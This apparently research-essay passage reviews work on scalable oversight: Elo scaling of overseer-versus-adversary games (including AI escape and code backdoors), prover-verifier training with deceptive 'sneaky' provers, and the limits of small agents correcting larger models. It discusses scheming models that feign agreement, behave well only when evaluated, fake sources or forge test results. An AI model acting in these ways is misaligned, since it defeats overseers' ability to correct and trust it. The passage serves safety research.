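Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. In the Elo system, the overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the adversary's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer that is 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of games.

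They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The table shows which role improved with general ability and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's task | Role that improves with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
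| Mafia | Identify one secret enemy among six players | Both, the overseer faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Overseer | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both, the adversary faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Mainly the overseer | 9.4 |

A judge choosing at random would score 50% in Debate, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games, so Debate's much higher success rate overstates its advantage. All four estimates assume nested oversight with the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

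Overseeing a stronger model through a chain of intermediate models makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point Elo advantage over an adversary of equal general ability, and that general ability raises both sides' skill by the same amount. Against an adversary 400 points stronger, the overseer is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer at each of the two steps is 100 points ahead, and both steps succeed 41% of the time. With four equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 33%. If the overseer had no initial advantage, two steps would succeed only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one.

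Real oversight could be easier or harder than these games. The models played an adversary because a prompt told them to, and all of them are now old. In the code game, stronger adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. None of the games requires the overseer to persuade the adversary, so they don't test whether a weaker participant can steer a stronger one.

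### Training a strong model to be checkable

Prover-verifier training narrows the gap between a weak overseer and a strong model by making the strong model's work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. They then trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

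Over several rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed at a ten-thousandth, perhaps because such a small verifier can't follow the solutions. It also failed when the two were equal, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure, but the second suggests that a supervisor can be too similar to the model it supervises.

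Training a prover to be checkable made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the earlier accuracy figures as 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for a model trained only to be right. They separated the two aims by training a 7-billion-parameter solver for accuracy and then a translator to rewrite its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method. That version did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which may have made the older method look worse than it is. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

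Both versions need the right answers during training, so they suit tasks where a developer can already check results. In both, the prover learns through rewards to write for the verifier, which doesn't give it any advice.

### The case against the participant role

The main objection to using a participant is that agents with bad aims could also influence the larger model. For example, Hsing and colleagues' defecting seed moved its Llama teammates further than the cooperative seed did.

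How much this matters depends on how well the larger model can tell the two apart. Let *s* be the share of messages that come from agents with good aims. The larger model follows a good message with probability *a* and gains *G*, and it follows a bad one with probability *b* and loses *L*. Listening pays only if

*s* · *a* · *G* > (1 − *s*) · *b* · *L*.

Suppose a bad message does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. If the model can't tell them apart, more than about 91% of the messages have to be good for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If it follows good messages ten times as often as bad ones, more than half have to be good. An attacker can lower the share of good messages, *s*, by sending more bad ones.

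Several oversight experiments suggest that one-sided persuasion gives the truth little advantage. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the consultants defending wrong answers improved more. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict, but it improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognize wrong solutions accurately. Carro and colleagues found that judges in a minority on panels of identical models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, though the reverse was true in mixed panels.

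In these cases, the receiver was usually no stronger than the persuader, so a larger model listening to a small one might judge better. The true answer also won more often when someone argued the other side. In Khan and colleagues' debates, more persuasive debaters gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. A participant that nobody contradicts is in the consultant's position, so the less favourable consultancy results are more relevant to it.

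Even if every participant had good aims, the model they are trying to correct might only appear to change. The 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues discusses scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. Such a model could say it agrees with a participant's correction and keep its original goal. Even a model without hidden goals can change its words without changing its decisions, as Qian's committee members did.

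A test of a participant therefore has to measure what the larger model does, including when that model has no reason to think the participant will find out. Judges face a similar problem, because a model might behave well only when it expects to be evaluated. But a judge that catches bad work can withhold the reward, while a participant can only object.

### Tying influence to identity, evidence and checkable claims

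The best reply to the first objection is that the larger model can be more open to some sources than to others. A developer could train it to accept only sound corrections, or give weight only to messages that meet some test.

One such test is to verify the sender's identity. Software could attach a cryptographic signature to a trusted agent's messages to identify their sender to the larger model. The signature has to come from outside the text because models can learn to fake a source. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to do this.

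Verifying a small agent's identity keeps impostors out, but it doesn't show that the agent's messages are right. A trusted agent may still be mistaken or repeat something false it has read. Giving it special weight would also make its influence depend more on authority granted by the developer, as a judge's does, and less on its ability to persuade.

Requiring an agent to show evidence for its claims addresses some of the mistakes. In the story experiments, Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marked quotations as verified if they matched the text, and told judges to trust only those. But consultants had the same tool, and model judges who heard only a consultant were right 54% of the time. A misleading case can consist entirely of real quotations. The debaters in the detective stories also had to keep to the facts, but style still changed the verdicts. Evidence seems to protect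 a receiver mainly when someone else can point out what it leaves out.

Checkable claims are the most promising of the three because they depend least on trust. If a small agent supplies an input that makes a program fail, the larger model can confirm the failure by running the program, however clever or well-meaning the agent is. Such claims also suit a small agent acting as a participant better than one acting as a judge, because the more capable model does the checking.

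However, the larger model has to check the smaller one's claims, and it may not do so. Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b mostly stopped checking for itself after it received a critic's comments. Some important claims, such as those about deployment in Smith and colleagues' code reviews, also can't be checked with the available material. A developer could have software run the check automatically and ignore claims it can't test, but that would also exclude true warnings that are hard to prove.

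These tests can help a larger model recognize a sound correction, which is enough if the model made an honest mistake. They don't solve the problem of hidden goals. If the model forged a test result on purpose, it already knows about the forgery, so the small agent has to act as a critic and take the proof to someone who can intervene.
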